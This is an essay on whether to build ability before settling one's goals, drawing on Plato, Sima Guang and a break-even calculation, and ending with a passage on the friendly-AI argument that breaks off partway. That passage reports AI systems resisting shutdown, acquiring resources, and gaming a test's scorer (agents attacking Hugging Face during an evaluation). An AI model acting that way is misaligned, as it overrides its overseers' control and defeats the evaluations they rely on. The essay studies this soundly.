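# Should you get better at achieving goals before you are confident in them?

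## What is the rule, and what does it ask of a person?

Some people think you should not improve your ability to achieve goals until you are confident in those goals. Their reason is that practical reasoning includes both choosing goals and achieving them, and a person can get better at achieving them while neglecting the choice. For instance, someone might learn to plan, save and persuade without ever asking whether the results are worth having. These skills serve bad goals as readily as good ones, so a person who improves at them does more damage when the goal is wrong.

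### The exchange of 2016

One plain statement of the rule dates from a July 2016 discussion on an internet forum devoted to better reasoning. Members were arguing about whether the forum's reading material neglected instrumental rationality, roughly the skill of getting what one wants, in favour of epistemic rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs. One commenter thought the neglect was partial. The forum had a fair amount on decision theory (the mathematics of choice under uncertainty) and Bayesian thinking (revising probabilities as evidence comes in), both of which the commenter counted as instrumental. It had little on rules of thumb, or on how someone with limited time and attention should cope.

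The commenter then suggested that the imbalance arose because members seemed to share an unwritten belief that instrumental rationality is useless or harmful without epistemic rationality. The commenter thought they should debate this belief openly. People worried about artificial intelligence argued this way about machines, and the commenter saw no reason why the argument should not apply to humans. On this view, accurate belief should come first, and a person should not try to get better at achieving goals unless very confident in them.

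That last step overlooks some distinctions. The rule concerns only beliefs about goals, but accurate beliefs also include beliefs about ordinary facts, such as bus timetables. Someone with a sound goal and a poor grasp of the facts needs to learn the facts, and the rule gives them no reason to hold back. "Useless or harmful" also combines two different cases. If ability without good judgement is merely useless, building it wastes time, and there is a case for doing something else first. There is a case for refraining only if it is harmful, and even then a person could build ability and judgement together. The rule needs more support than the comment gave it, though the comment was only a few lines in a casual thread.

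One reply called the whole idea backwards, arguing that people want to win and that accurate prediction is one of several means to that. On this forum, "winning" means getting outcomes one ranks higher, whether or not anyone else loses. Members often returned to this dispute. *Don't Believe Wrong Things*, a post from the same circle, includes a case that favours winning over accuracy. A man stops going to church, starts sleeping in on Sundays, loses the standing he had built there, and drifts towards movements that may be worse for him than most churches.

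The case does show that accuracy can have drawbacks. It is weaker evidence against the rule, because nobody can judge the man's result without first saying what he wanted. The commenter who proposed the rule made much the same point in the thread, arguing that a person who does not know what winning is cannot tell whether accurate predictions help. The critic replied that one can win without knowing what winning is, and cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which means doing something well without understanding it. The rule's proposer called that luck, which is probably too strong a word. People brought up in decent families and trades often live good lives by following goals they never examined, because others had already done some of the examining. But how far anyone can rely on this depends on where their goals came from.

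The other main reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that being able to meet many goals is useful to someone who has not yet settled on any. The rule's proposer agreed, but said that actually meeting wrong goals is not useful. A commenter then questioned the word "wrong", arguing that whether a goal is correct depends on whose it is, and that a person's present goal is correct for that person simply because it is theirs. On this view, anyone who leaves the decision to a later self should keep as many options open as possible for that self. The commenters disagreed about what makes a goal wrong, and about whether the trouble lies in having an ability or in using it.

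### A student who may want to be a doctor

A seventeen-year-old student may or may not want to be a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines a person as instrumentally rational to the extent that she adopts suitable means to her ends, whatever those ends are. If the student wants a place at medical school and signs up for the entrance exam in time, she is instrumentally rational, whether or not medicine is a good idea. Epistemic rationality is forming accurate beliefs, such as beliefs about how many applicants get in and what junior doctors do all night. If there are truths about what is worth wanting, it includes forming accurate beliefs about those too. If there are no such truths, choosing goals well is a separate skill from finding things out, and better beliefs will help with it only indirectly.

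Philosophers often use "instrumental rationality" to mean coherence, which is narrower than skill. Suppose the student intends to get into medical school and believes she will get in only if she now intends to sit the exam, but refuses to form that intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is considerable agreement that she violates some requirement, but much less on which requirement it is or whether she ought to comply with it. She can repair the incoherence by signing up for the exam or by giving up on medicine. The rule is compatible with coherence, but it concerns ability, meaning the skills, money, health and contacts that make success more likely once she has chosen. A perfectly coherent person may have very little ability.

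A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Medicine could be a final goal for the student, but she more likely wants it because it would let her help sick people, give her a safe income, or win her parents' approval. If she ultimately wants the income, her doubts about medicine are doubts about means, and looking up salaries may resolve them, though it won't if she ultimately wants approval.

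An ability is general if it serves many different goals, as health, savings and clear writing do. It is specific if it serves one goal or a few related goals, as knowledge of drug doses does. The difference is one of degree. Knowledge of biology, for example, falls in between, since it helps doctors, vets and science teachers. The two kinds of ability also seem to serve goals in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers count something as a means to an end if it causes the end, forms part of it, fulfils a precondition for it, or prevents something that might prevent it, as vaccination keeps illness from spoiling a school year. General abilities seem to work mostly by removing obstacles and meeting preconditions. Good health and savings do this for almost any goal a student might have. Stitching a wound, by contrast, is part of a surgeon's job and of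 very few others.

### What it is to be wrong about a goal

Whether and how the student could be wrong to want to be a doctor depends on where reasons for action come from. In desire-based theories, these reasons come from what a person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a subjective theory from an objective one.

According to the subjective theory, people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole, given what they believe about their circumstances. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. The standard example is a man who wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to smoke. Smoking would carry out his intention but conflict with what he most wants. The student is in the same position if she applies to medical school because everyone in her family did, when she most wants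 to make furniture.

Under the objective theory, a person's reasons depend on her actual circumstances rather than the ones she believes she is in. If a woman wants a gin and tonic but the bottle she thinks is gin contains petrol, she has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, even though the plan fits her beliefs. The student makes the same kind of mistake if she expects long talks at the bedside and the job turns out to be mostly paperwork.

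Strictly, a person's strongest final goals cannot be mistaken under either theory. She can only misjudge which of her desires are strongest or what would satisfy them. The rule covers more kinds of mistake if we also count the desires she would have after learning more and thinking carefully. A final goal is then mistaken if she would give it up under those conditions.

Value-based theories hold that what a person has reason to pursue depends on what is valuable independently of her wants. The encyclopedia's example is a madman whose strongest intrinsic desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for it. He is fully coherent and has his facts right. Desire-based theories imply that he ought to intend to press the button, while value-based theories presumably imply that he ought not to. Similarly, suppose the student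 wants to go into medicine so that frightened people will depend on her, and no amount of reflection would rid her of that desire. She has made no mistake by the standard of her own desires, but she may have made a serious one by the standard of value.

We can take the rule seriously without settling this dispute. In *Instrumental Rationality*, a 2005 contribution to a debate with the philosopher Joseph Raz, Sobel pointed out that people who disagree about what makes things valuable can agree that they each need some notion of the right answer for an agent, setting aside the limits on what the agent knows. The rule makes sense as long as there is a right answer, because a person can then miss it and can be more or less confident of having found it.

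The rule requires different work under each view, though. If reasons rest on desires, the student should study herself and the job, because her own reactions are a large part of the evidence. She could spend a week on a ward, notice which subjects she reads about without being told to, and ask doctors in their forties what they regret. Her reactions count for less if reasons rest on value independent of her desires. She then has to compare what medicine does for people with what else she could do, and listen to critics of her aims as well as to friends. She may well end up less confident than she began. The views also differ on whose losses matter. On a desire-based theory, harm to patients makes her goal mistaken only if she cares about patients, or would on reflection, whereas on a value-based theory it can count whether she cares or not.

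The madman is also an awkward case for the rule, because it tests for confidence and he may have plenty. If so, the rule lets him become more capable while it holds back a student who is honest enough to doubt. A defender can answer that confidence has to be earned through evidence and reflection. That answer works on a value-based view, at least if honest reflection tends to reveal what is valuable. On a desire-based view it may fail, because the madman could reflect indefinitely and still want his war.

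### How strictly to read it

On the strictest reading of the rule, a person should not improve any ability until she is confident in her goals, and the 2016 wording comes close to this. The student would stop preparing for the exam. She would also stop saving, exercising and learning to write, since all of these make her better able to reach her goals, including medicine. One useful and harmless ability is enough to refute this reading. The rule's proposer nearly gave such an example by granting that being able to meet many goals is useful, so even they probably did not hold the strict version.

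On a milder reading, a person who doubts her goals should spend her next hour of effort settling them before she works on her ability to achieve them. This fits the commenter's other remark, that a focus on epistemic rationality should come first. If the student has a free Saturday, she talks to doctors instead of doing practice papers. The claim is about which activity is worth more at the time, so it can be true on Saturday and false by Sunday, once more conversations would only repeat the ones she has had. It requires only that practice papers be worth less than the conversations, even if they do her no harm.

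On the most modest reading, the rule applies only to abilities that are dangerous or hard to give up. The student goes on running, saving and writing essays, and she can even practise for the exam, but she does not yet take out a large loan or sign a contract that ties her to years of training. Those commitments risk entrenchment, in which skill, habit or investment in pursuing a goal makes that goal harder to change. After four years of anatomy she will have reasons to stay (debts, friends, a title she has almost earned) that have little to do with whether she should have started. Danger is a separate concern, because a person can do grave harm with an ability she could easily have given up. Few of the student's abilities could do such harm, unlike the ability to make poisons.

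People disagreed in 2016 partly because they were responding to different readings of the rule. The usefulness of general ability is a strong objection to the strict version but a weak one to the modest version, which already lets the student keep her savings and her health. It has some force against the priority version, but only when an hour spent on ability would do more for her than an hour spent on her goals.

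### Having an ability and using it

On every reading, the rule restricts what a person acquires or when, but most of the harm comes from what she does afterwards. A student who passes an entrance exam and never enrols loses the evenings she spent studying, and passing does not oblige her to enrol. To get from "meeting wrong goals is bad" to "do not become able to meet them", a defender of the rule also needs the premise that a person who gains an ability will probably use it on her current goal before she finds out that the goal is mistaken.

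Philosophers have argued about a related premise using a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jackson and Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. He has to accept the commission first, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch gets the same request and very probably would write it. It seems that Dispatch should accept and that Procrastinate perhaps should not. If so, what people ought to take on now depends partly on what they will probably do with it later, and the rule relies on this kind of premise.

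Benjamin Kiesewetter has objected that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, then he cannot do everything he ought to do. One way to avoid the clash is to say that he ought to accept and write it, and that predicting his own laziness does not excuse him. By the same reasoning, the student ought to learn what is useful and then use it well, and expecting to use it badly does not excuse her from preparing. This is easy to accept if she thinks she is unlikely to use it badly. But if she knows that every prize she has won so far took her further along a path she never chose, it would be strange for her to ignore that when deciding whether to sit the exam.

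## Why would ability harm someone who is wrong about what to want?

The student's suspicion about her prizes has a long history. In the fourth century BC Plato argued that money, strength and even courage leave a person worse off if he does not know how to use them. Later Greek and Chinese writers made similar arguments, sometimes about a person's own powers and sometimes about whom a ruler should employ. If they are right, there is a good reason for the rule. But they do not say how high the chance of having the wrong goal must be before more ability becomes a bad thing. Simple arithmetic helps answer that.

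### Socrates and Cleinias

Plato's argument comes from the *Euthydemus*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2* (1924). Socrates is talking to a young man called Cleinias while two brothers, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, listen. The brothers teach argument, and Socrates wants to show them how one might persuade someone young to care about wisdom. He and Cleinias have already agreed that people with many good things, such as wealth, health and beauty, will be happy. Socrates then goes back over this in steps:

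1. A good thing benefits its owner only if he uses it. Food does nothing for a man who does not eat it, and a carpenter with tools and plenty of wood gains nothing until he does some carpentry.
2. He also has to use it rightly. Using a thing wrongly does harm, whereas leaving it alone does neither harm nor good.
3. Knowledge produces right use, as knowledge of carpentry does with wood.
4. A person without sense makes fewer mistakes if he does less, so he does less harm and is less miserable.
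5. People do less when they are poor, weak, without high position, cowardly, idle, slow, or dim of sight and hearing.
6. So wealth, strength and the rest are worse than their opposites when ignorance guides them, and the more they can accomplish, the worse they are. When wisdom guides them they are better than their opposites. In themselves they are worth nothing.

On this argument, strong people get more done, which is good for them if they are wise and bad for them if they are ignorant. That is nearly enough to defend the rule.

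Cleinias agrees to nearly everything at once, but he might have questioned several of these steps. He accepts that leaving a thing unused does neither good nor harm, but sometimes it does a lot of harm. Suppose a strong swimmer with no idea what he wants from life passes a pond where a child is drowning. If he doesn't use his strength, the child dies. Socrates could reply that the swimmer knows what is best to do at the pond, whatever he thinks about the rest of his life. That seems right, but it means people can be wise about some things and ignorant about others. An ability may then be good for them even while they are wrong about their larger goals.

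The claim that a senseless person is better off doing less is also doubtful, because he gets fewer things right as well as making fewer mistakes. Suppose someone acts ten times and succeeds seven times, and each success helps him as much as each mistake hurts him. He comes out four ahead. If he acts only five times at the same rate of success, he makes half as many mistakes but comes out only two ahead. Socrates can ignore the lost successes only if ignorant people hardly ever succeed. He seems to think so, because he asks whether anyone can benefit from his possessions without understanding and wisdom, and clearly expects the answer no. That may be true of a complete fool, but most people know something about what to want, and they usually have several goals, some better than others.

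Weakness can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. It protects people only when it stops a bad plan or reduces its scale. A man with poor sight goes out less, but he is more likely to step in front of a cart when he does. A coward who runs away may get his comrades killed. Clumsiness can also make a bad plan do more damage, since a poisoner who mixes up the cups may kill guests he had no wish to harm.

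Socrates also relies on a guess about how people behave. He says that goods do no harm unless someone uses them, so strength harms ignorant people only if they use it. He never argues that they will. He only asks Cleinias whether the weak or the strong are likely to do less, and Cleinias says the weak. That is probably true of most people, but it is a prediction about behavior, like the prediction that Professor Procrastinate will never write his review. It could be false of a particular person who knows her own habits well.

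### What kind of wisdom, and what to do about lacking it

Socrates may not be talking about goals. His examples of wisdom include a general on campaign, a doctor treating the sick, and a carpenter. They all know how to get a result, which looks like ability. If a carpenter ruins good timber because he cannot cut a joint, his goal is fine and he needs more skill. If "ignorance" covers his case, Socrates is partly arguing for becoming more able. His argument supports the rule only if the ignorance that makes strength dangerous is ignorance about what to use it for.

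The two brothers are a better example of that sort of ignorance. *Complex Wisdom in the Euthydemus* presents them as a danger facing anyone who hopes to become a philosopher. They have mastered words and can draw fine distinctions, a skill that can be used to make things clear or obscure. It can ruin someone who has nothing else. But according to the paper, philosophy depends on this skill, so an aspiring philosopher can't stay safe by refusing to learn it.

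Socrates does not recommend weakness either. Although he has just got Cleinias to agree that a fool is better off poor, he doesn't tell him to give his money away. He says that everyone should prepare himself "by all available means" to be as wise as possible, and that a young man should want wisdom from his father much more than money and be willing to do any honourable service to get it. Someone who is strong and ignorant can remove the danger by losing either the strength or the ignorance, and Socrates cares only about the ignorance. The rule adds that people should put off gaining strength in the meantime. One could argue for this from Socrates' premises, but he doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

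If wisdom is not enough for happiness by itself, a person would also have a reason not to neglect his health and wealth while becoming wise. Readers have often taken Socrates to mean that wisdom is enough. Jones (2013), in *Wisdom and Happiness in Euthydemus 278–282*, argues that Socrates neither asserts nor assumes this, and that it fits badly with his argument. Jones's reading seems natural, since Socrates says that wealth and health are greater goods than their opposites when wisdom guides them. On this reading, someone who spent twenty years becoming wise and let his health and savings go would have lost something he could by then have used well.

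### Alcibiades puts off his sacrifice

Another Greek dialogue, *Alcibiades II*, comes closer to the rule. It carries Plato's name, but in the introduction to the text Project Gutenberg published in 1999, the editor writes that no modern critic will maintain that Plato wrote it. The editor suggests it dates from the second or third century BC and calls its reasoning "poor and weak". Still, the dialogue has the interesting idea of using prayer to think about ability.

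Alcibiades, an ambitious Athenian, is on his way to pray to Zeus when Socrates stops him and points out that the gods may grant whatever he asks. Oedipus once prayed that his sons would divide their inheritance by the sword, and they did. A granted prayer removes every practical obstacle, so the only protection left is to have asked for the right thing. Socrates then supposes that the god offers to make Alcibiades tyrant of Athens, then of all Greece, then of Europe. Alcibiades admits that he would be delighted, but that he would refuse if he were likely to use the power badly.

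Socrates gives examples of people who got what they wanted and regretted it. A man murdered Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia, to take his place, and held power for three or four days before others killed him. Some Athenians who sought military command ended up in exile. Some parents prayed for children and then had wicked ones, or good ones who died. These cases show that people often misjudge what success will bring. They are weaker evidence that ability usually harms people, because Socrates picks the disappointed and leaves out the contented generals and parents. Several of his examples also involve bad luck. Parents who lose a good child may wish they had never had one, but that doesn't mean they were wrong to want a child.

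In the most original example, Alcibiades decides to kill his guardian, the statesman Pericles, but does not recognise him when he gets to the house. However often he tries, he never strikes, because he wants to kill Pericles and not just anyone. His ignorance protects them both. An accurate belief about an ordinary fact, like strength or money, helps a person carry out whatever he has decided to do. This is a problem for the 2016 commenter's view that accurate beliefs in general should come before skill at achieving goals, because learning to recognise Pericles would help Alcibiades commit murder.

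Socrates concludes more generally that all the other sciences will more often than not injure a person who lacks knowledge of the best. He imagines a city full of good archers, flute-players, athletes, soldiers and orators where nobody knows when, or on whom, it is better to use these arts, and Alcibiades agrees that it would be a bad city. Socrates adds that a soul will be safer if it does not set sail until it has knowledge of the best, and that chasing wealth or bodily strength without it makes misfortune more likely. This is nearly the strict version of the rule, but "more often than not" is milder than anything in the *Euthydemus* because it allows that ignorant people sometimes benefit from their abilities.

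Alcibiades does much less in response to the conclusion than the talk of ships suggests. He puts off one sacrifice and the prayer that goes with it, but he does not give up riding or public speaking, and Socrates does not ask him to. Postponing the prayer is sensible because a god might grant it at once and Alcibiades might not be able to take it back. His response fits the modest version of the rule, which covers only abilities that are dangerous or hard to give up.

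Socrates also mentions a way to keep praying despite ignorance. He quotes a poet who asked Zeus to grant people what is good, whether they pray for it or not, and to avert whatever they ask for by mistake. Spartans, he says, ask only for what is good and beautiful and leave the details to the gods. Someone who prays like this can be quite wrong about what is good without coming to harm, provided that whoever is listening knows better and is willing to refuse. A person today might ask a blunt friend to stop him from signing anything foolish, though a friend is less reliable than a god. Socrates suspects that Alcibiades is too conceited to use the Spartan prayer, so he advises him to keep silent for now.

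Alcibiades then asks how long he must wait and who will teach him. Socrates says only that the teacher is someone who cares about him, and that a mist must first come off his soul. Alcibiades accepts this, which may be part of why the editor found him "stupid and heavy-in-hand".

### Clitophon asks for the next step

In the short dialogue *Cleitophon* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1929), Clitophon tells Socrates what he admires in his teaching and what annoys him about it. Some scholars doubt that Plato wrote this dialogue too, though *Just Silence in Plato's Clitophon* (Gassaway, 2019) lists several who have answered the doubts.

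Clitophon has heard Socrates say that it is better not to use a thing, whether eyes, ears or the whole body, than to use it without knowing how. A man who cannot use his own lyre cannot use his neighbour's either. According to Clitophon, Socrates applied the same principle to the soul and concluded that a man who does not know how to use his soul would do better to leave it at rest and not live or, if he has to live, to live as a slave and hand control of his will to someone who has learned to steer people.

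This principle goes much further than the rule. It is hard to believe even about lyres, since nobody learns to play one without first playing it badly, and a beginner's wrong notes do little harm. It is more plausible for things that do serious damage the first time someone misuses them, such as a loaded catapult.

Gassaway points out a conflict in the seemingly more practical option of handing over the rudder. Clitophon wants to know what justice is, but he also thinks an ignorant person should submit his mind once and for all to someone who knows. If he submits, he stops doing the thinking by which he might come to know anything himself. Choosing a guide is also difficult, because a man who does not know what is best is in a poor position to judge who does. Clitophon ends up saying he will go to Thrasymachus, a rival teacher, and to anyone else he can find. If he chooses badly, he will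 use his abilities to carry out someone else's mistake.

Clitophon's main complaint is that Socrates tells people to care about virtue and then stops. Someone who urged people to look after their bodies could name the arts that do that, gymnastics and medicine. So Clitophon asked Socrates' companions which art looks after the soul, and they said justice. He then asked what justice produces, as medicine produces health. They offered the beneficial, the right, the useful and the profitable, and he replied that every art aims at those. A better speaker said justice produces friendship between citizens, then explained friendship as agreement and agreement as knowledge, but could not say what the knowledge was about. Socrates himself told Clitophon that justice means helping friends and harming enemies, but it later turned out that the just man harms nobody.

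Clitophon decides that Socrates either doesn't know or won't tell him. He grants that Socrates is enormously valuable to people who have not yet heard the exhortation, but says that for someone who has already accepted it, Socrates is almost a hindrance to becoming virtuous and happy.

The dialogue ends without a reply. Gassaway suggests that silence might be right, because an answer could push Clitophon back towards conventional opinions about justice and leave him worse off. That may be true of Clitophon, but it doesn't help someone who is willing to think for herself and still wants to know where to begin.

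The complaint applies to the rule as well as to Socrates. Telling someone to wait until she is confident is useful only if she has some way of becoming confident. The student has one, because she can spend a week on a ward. Someone who accepts the rule without a next step has given up getting better at things, and may not notice because she still thinks she is waiting.

### Better a fool than a clever scoundrel

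In China the same worry arose over whom to employ. Sima Guang was a historian and minister who led the opponents of Wang Anshi's reforms, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Sima Guang (Ssu-ma Kuang) 司馬光 1019-1086*. In 1070 he asked for a transfer away from the capital and devoted himself to a huge history of China, whose title means roughly "mirror of good governance". Near its start he describes the fall of Zhi Bo, a lord whose talent exceeded his virtue, and adds his own comment.

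Shi Kuanwen (施寬文), who teaches at a university in Taiwan, quotes the main parts of Sima Guang's argument. Sima Guang writes that a ruler who cannot get sages or gentlemen should take a fool before a petty man, meaning one whose talent exceeds his virtue. He adds that since ancient times many rebellious ministers and ruinous sons had ample talent but too little virtue, and that Zhi Bo was only one of them. Shi explains that rulers often faced this choice because people with both talent and virtue are so rare. Confucian thought had long preferred virtue to talent. Confucius said that if a man had all the gifts of the Duke of Zhou, who put down a rebellion and set up the rites of a dynasty, but was arrogant and stingy, the rest of him was not worth looking at.

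Sima Guang's advice makes sense if a fool who means harm seldom manages to do much of it, but less sense if the job itself is dangerous. A fool in charge of a flood barrier may cause as many deaths by mistake as a scoundrel would through malice. The ruler might then do better to appoint a talented man of doubtful virtue and a second man to watch him.

We should also be careful about applying the advice to oneself. A ruler judges other people's characters from outside and can dismiss a minister, but a person who asks whether she should become more capable is judging herself, and she may be the last to notice what is wrong with her aims. A virtuous person can also have the wrong goals. An honest, kind man may devote his life to a cure that doesn't work, although his honesty might make him more willing to listen when someone shows him the results.

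The Chinese Text Project's *智行* ("Wisdom and Conduct"), a chapter from a much older book, asks whether a sage would choose clear-sighted scholars or sincere and upright ones if nobody could be both. The author answers that a sage would choose the clear-sighted, because clear sight can enrich the people and bring everything to its full development. This answer puts cleverness before conduct, the opposite of Sima Guang's order, but the two views may be closer than they seem. One of the author's main examples is the emperor Yao, who saw what certain men were really like when his advisers were recommending them for office. That takes more than talent; it takes good judgment about what and whom to support, which is nearer to what Socrates calls wisdom.

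### How likely must the goal be right?

Ability harms a person with a bad goal and helps a person with a good one, so someone who is unsure whether her goal is good needs to weigh the possible harm against the possible benefit. The simple calculation below is an illustration made up for this report and does not come from Plato or Sima Guang.

- *a* is her ability, meaning the chance that she achieves what she pursues.
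- *p* is the chance that her goal is right.
- *G* is the gain if she achieves a right goal.
- *H* is the harm if she achieves a wrong one.

Suppose that nothing happens if she fails. She achieves a right goal with chance *ap* and a wrong one with chance *a*(1 − *p*). The expected value, which is the average result for many people in her position, is then

*a*[*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*].

Her ability multiplies the quantity in the square brackets, so she gains from becoming more able if that quantity is positive and loses if it is negative. It is positive when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*G* + *H*). This threshold does not depend on her present ability.

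If a wrong goal does no harm, *H* is zero and more ability is never harmful. If a wrong goal does as much harm as a right one does good, more ability helps only if she is more than 50% likely to be right. If it does nine times as much harm, she needs to be more than 90% likely to be right. Suppose she is 70% likely to be right, and a right goal would gain her 10. If a wrong goal would lose her 10, raising her ability from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the expected value from 0.8 to 3.2. If it would lose her 90, the same increase in ability lowers the expected value from −4 to −16.

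Socrates' argument in the *Euthydemus* is the case where *p* is zero. Any extra ability then makes things worse as long as wrong goals do some harm, so he never has to ask how much harm a mistake does. For anyone with a reasonable chance of being right, the size of the harm matters a great deal. The student's evenings of practice could easily do more good than harm in expectation while a demagogue's lessons in public speaking do the opposite, even if both were equally unsure of their goals.

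People also catch some of their mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that she discovers a wrong goal in time to prevent all the harm. The expected harm from achieving a wrong goal is then (1 − *q*)*H*, which replaces *H* in the threshold. With *H* = 9*G* and *q* = 0.8, the expected harm is 1.8*G*, and the threshold is 1.8/2.8, or about 64%.

| Harm from a wrong goal | Chance of catching it in time | Ability helps if the goal is more likely right than |
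|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0% |
| Equal to the gain | 0% | 50% |
| Nine times the gain | 0% | 90% |
| Nine times the gain | 50% | 82% |
| Nine times the gain | 80% | 64% |
| Nine times the gain | 90% | 47% |

So a person who cannot become much surer of her goal may still make it safe to get better at pursuing it, by arranging to find out sooner if she is wrong.

Greater ability may change the chance of catching a mistake. For example, a fast worker can finish before anyone objects. Suppose *H* = 9*G* and a person has a 75% chance of being right, an ability of 0.2, and an 80% chance of catching a mistake. The expected value is 0.06*G*. If her ability rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the expected value rises to 0.24*G*. But if the chance of catching a mistake also falls to 40%, the expected value drops to −0.48*G*. Entrenchment could cause this fall, because someone who has worked toward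 a goal for years may be slow to admit that it was wrong. The chance of catching a mistake could also rise with ability, if what she learns while training helps her notice the mistake.

The *p* in the formula is the chance that she is right given her evidence, not how sure she feels. If wrong goals do nine times as much harm as right ones do good, a person who feels 95% sure will think that more ability helps her. But if people with her evidence are right only 70% of the time, more ability makes her worse off on average.

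The formula also leaves out the time and money that training takes, which can make it not worthwhile even when a wrong goal would do no harm. If a right goal is worth 100, and a course takes time and money worth 4 and raises her chance of success by ten percentage points, the course is worthwhile only if she is more than 40% likely to be right. The formula also ignores the harm that failure can do, as in the case of the clumsy poisoner. And it puts everyone's gains and losses on a single scale, although the gains may go to her and the harm to her patients.

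The formula also simplifies by treating a goal as either right or wrong. A proxy goal can be roughly right when someone pursues it gently but harmful when she pursues it hard, so *p* might fall as ability rises. The formula also counts only one goal. If the student gives up medicine, her savings and her clear writing will still help with whatever she chooses next, which is close to Kant's point about teaching children skills before anyone knows what they will want. The calculated threshold is probably too high for general abilities like these.

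## Does the argument about artificial intelligence apply to people?

The break-even calculation left out goals that are roughly right and do harm only when someone very able pursues them. Such goals are central to the case for friendly AI, meaning artificial intelligence designed to be benevolent, and the 2016 commenter applied that case to humans. The term "friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he set out to analyse how an AI's psychology is likely to differ from a human's. If the two differ a lot, an argument about machines may fail for people.

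### The case for friendly AI

The argument starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system with any level of intelligence could have any final goal, with some exceptions. A machine might be brilliant at planning and have no goal except making paperclips. So we can't expect a system's goals to improve just because it gets better at achieving them.

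People also leave things out when they tell a machine what to aim for. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish was harmless until he gained the power to carry it out, and then he starved because his food turned to gold too.

Switching the machine off when this happens might be difficult. Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would resist even if nobody programmed it to fear death, because it can't win at chess while it is off. Staying on would help with almost any other goal too.

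A recent incident fits part of this argument. In July 2026, AI agents from the company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The score was a proxy goal, since the testers wanted to measure skill, and the agents used their skill to pursue the score. METR, which evaluates AI systems, based its conclusion on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, but there was so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it described as often unreliable. If METR is right, capable systems sometimes pursue a proxy goal in ways nobody wanted. The claim that a slightly wrong goal leads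 to disaster goes much further, and people have mostly argued for it with mathematics.

### What happens to the things left off the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The site's real value is the sum of its scores on all four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

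Suppose the site starts with a score of 1 on each measured feature and 7 on each of the other two, and that no score can fall below zero. These starting scores are arbitrary. The system raises the measured scores by taking resources from the other two features.

| Score on each measured feature | Score on each feature left out | Total the system sees | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
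| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system does just what the designers want. The site has little revenue and plenty of well-being, so a small amount of the limited resource produces seven times as much revenue as well-being. By the time every score is 5, that amount produces as much of one as the other, and real value has reached its maximum of 20. After that, raising revenue further lowers real value. The system keeps doing it because its measure leaves out what is lost. By the last row, its own measure has risen by 0.14 and real value has fallen by nearly 2.

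In the table the damage stops at 14.14 because no score can go below zero. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, a system that keeps optimising any list that leaves something out will eventually push real value below any given level, however low. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The other is that at least one feature left off the list can fall far enough. The proof doesn't show how long this takes, and the system may do a lot of good first.

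A goal can also go wrong by including too much. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a valuable end through a means. The end gives a large reward, *M*, but after each visit the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designer mistakenly adds a small reward, *M*/20, for each step the agent spends at the means. Suppose that reaching the end takes a hundred steps each time. An agent that goes for the end gets about *M*/100 per step, while one that stays at the means gets *M*/20, five times as much. So an agent that is good at maximising its reward never leaves the means. People do something similar when they save for a house and end up caring more about the balance than the house.

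Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study far more able systems. They compare a robot that knows nothing about the world or what anyone wants, which would probably fall over and lie there, with a superintelligent robot that knows the world well and has an arbitrary goal. The second robot would rearrange the world to suit its goal, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold somewhere between these two cases. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the choice of goal alone, its designers would have to give it an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

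In the paper's model, the danger comes from competence. A coding agent that maintained an energy grid's software and acted at random might cause a few minor problems, but even getting a change accepted would take a lot of skill. This is close to Socrates' view that ignorant people do less harm when they can do less.

The strict version of the rule has less support, though. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting a system's ability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces something valuable. The table shows why this is plausible. A system that could raise each measured score to 5 and no further would be ideal, even though its goal is wrong. Refusing to build any ability would leave the site at 16. It is hard to know where to stop, because the system's measured total is higher at 7 than at 5.

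### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Some of the same researchers also give a reason to think that an agent doesn't need a settled goal before becoming more capable. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a certain human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

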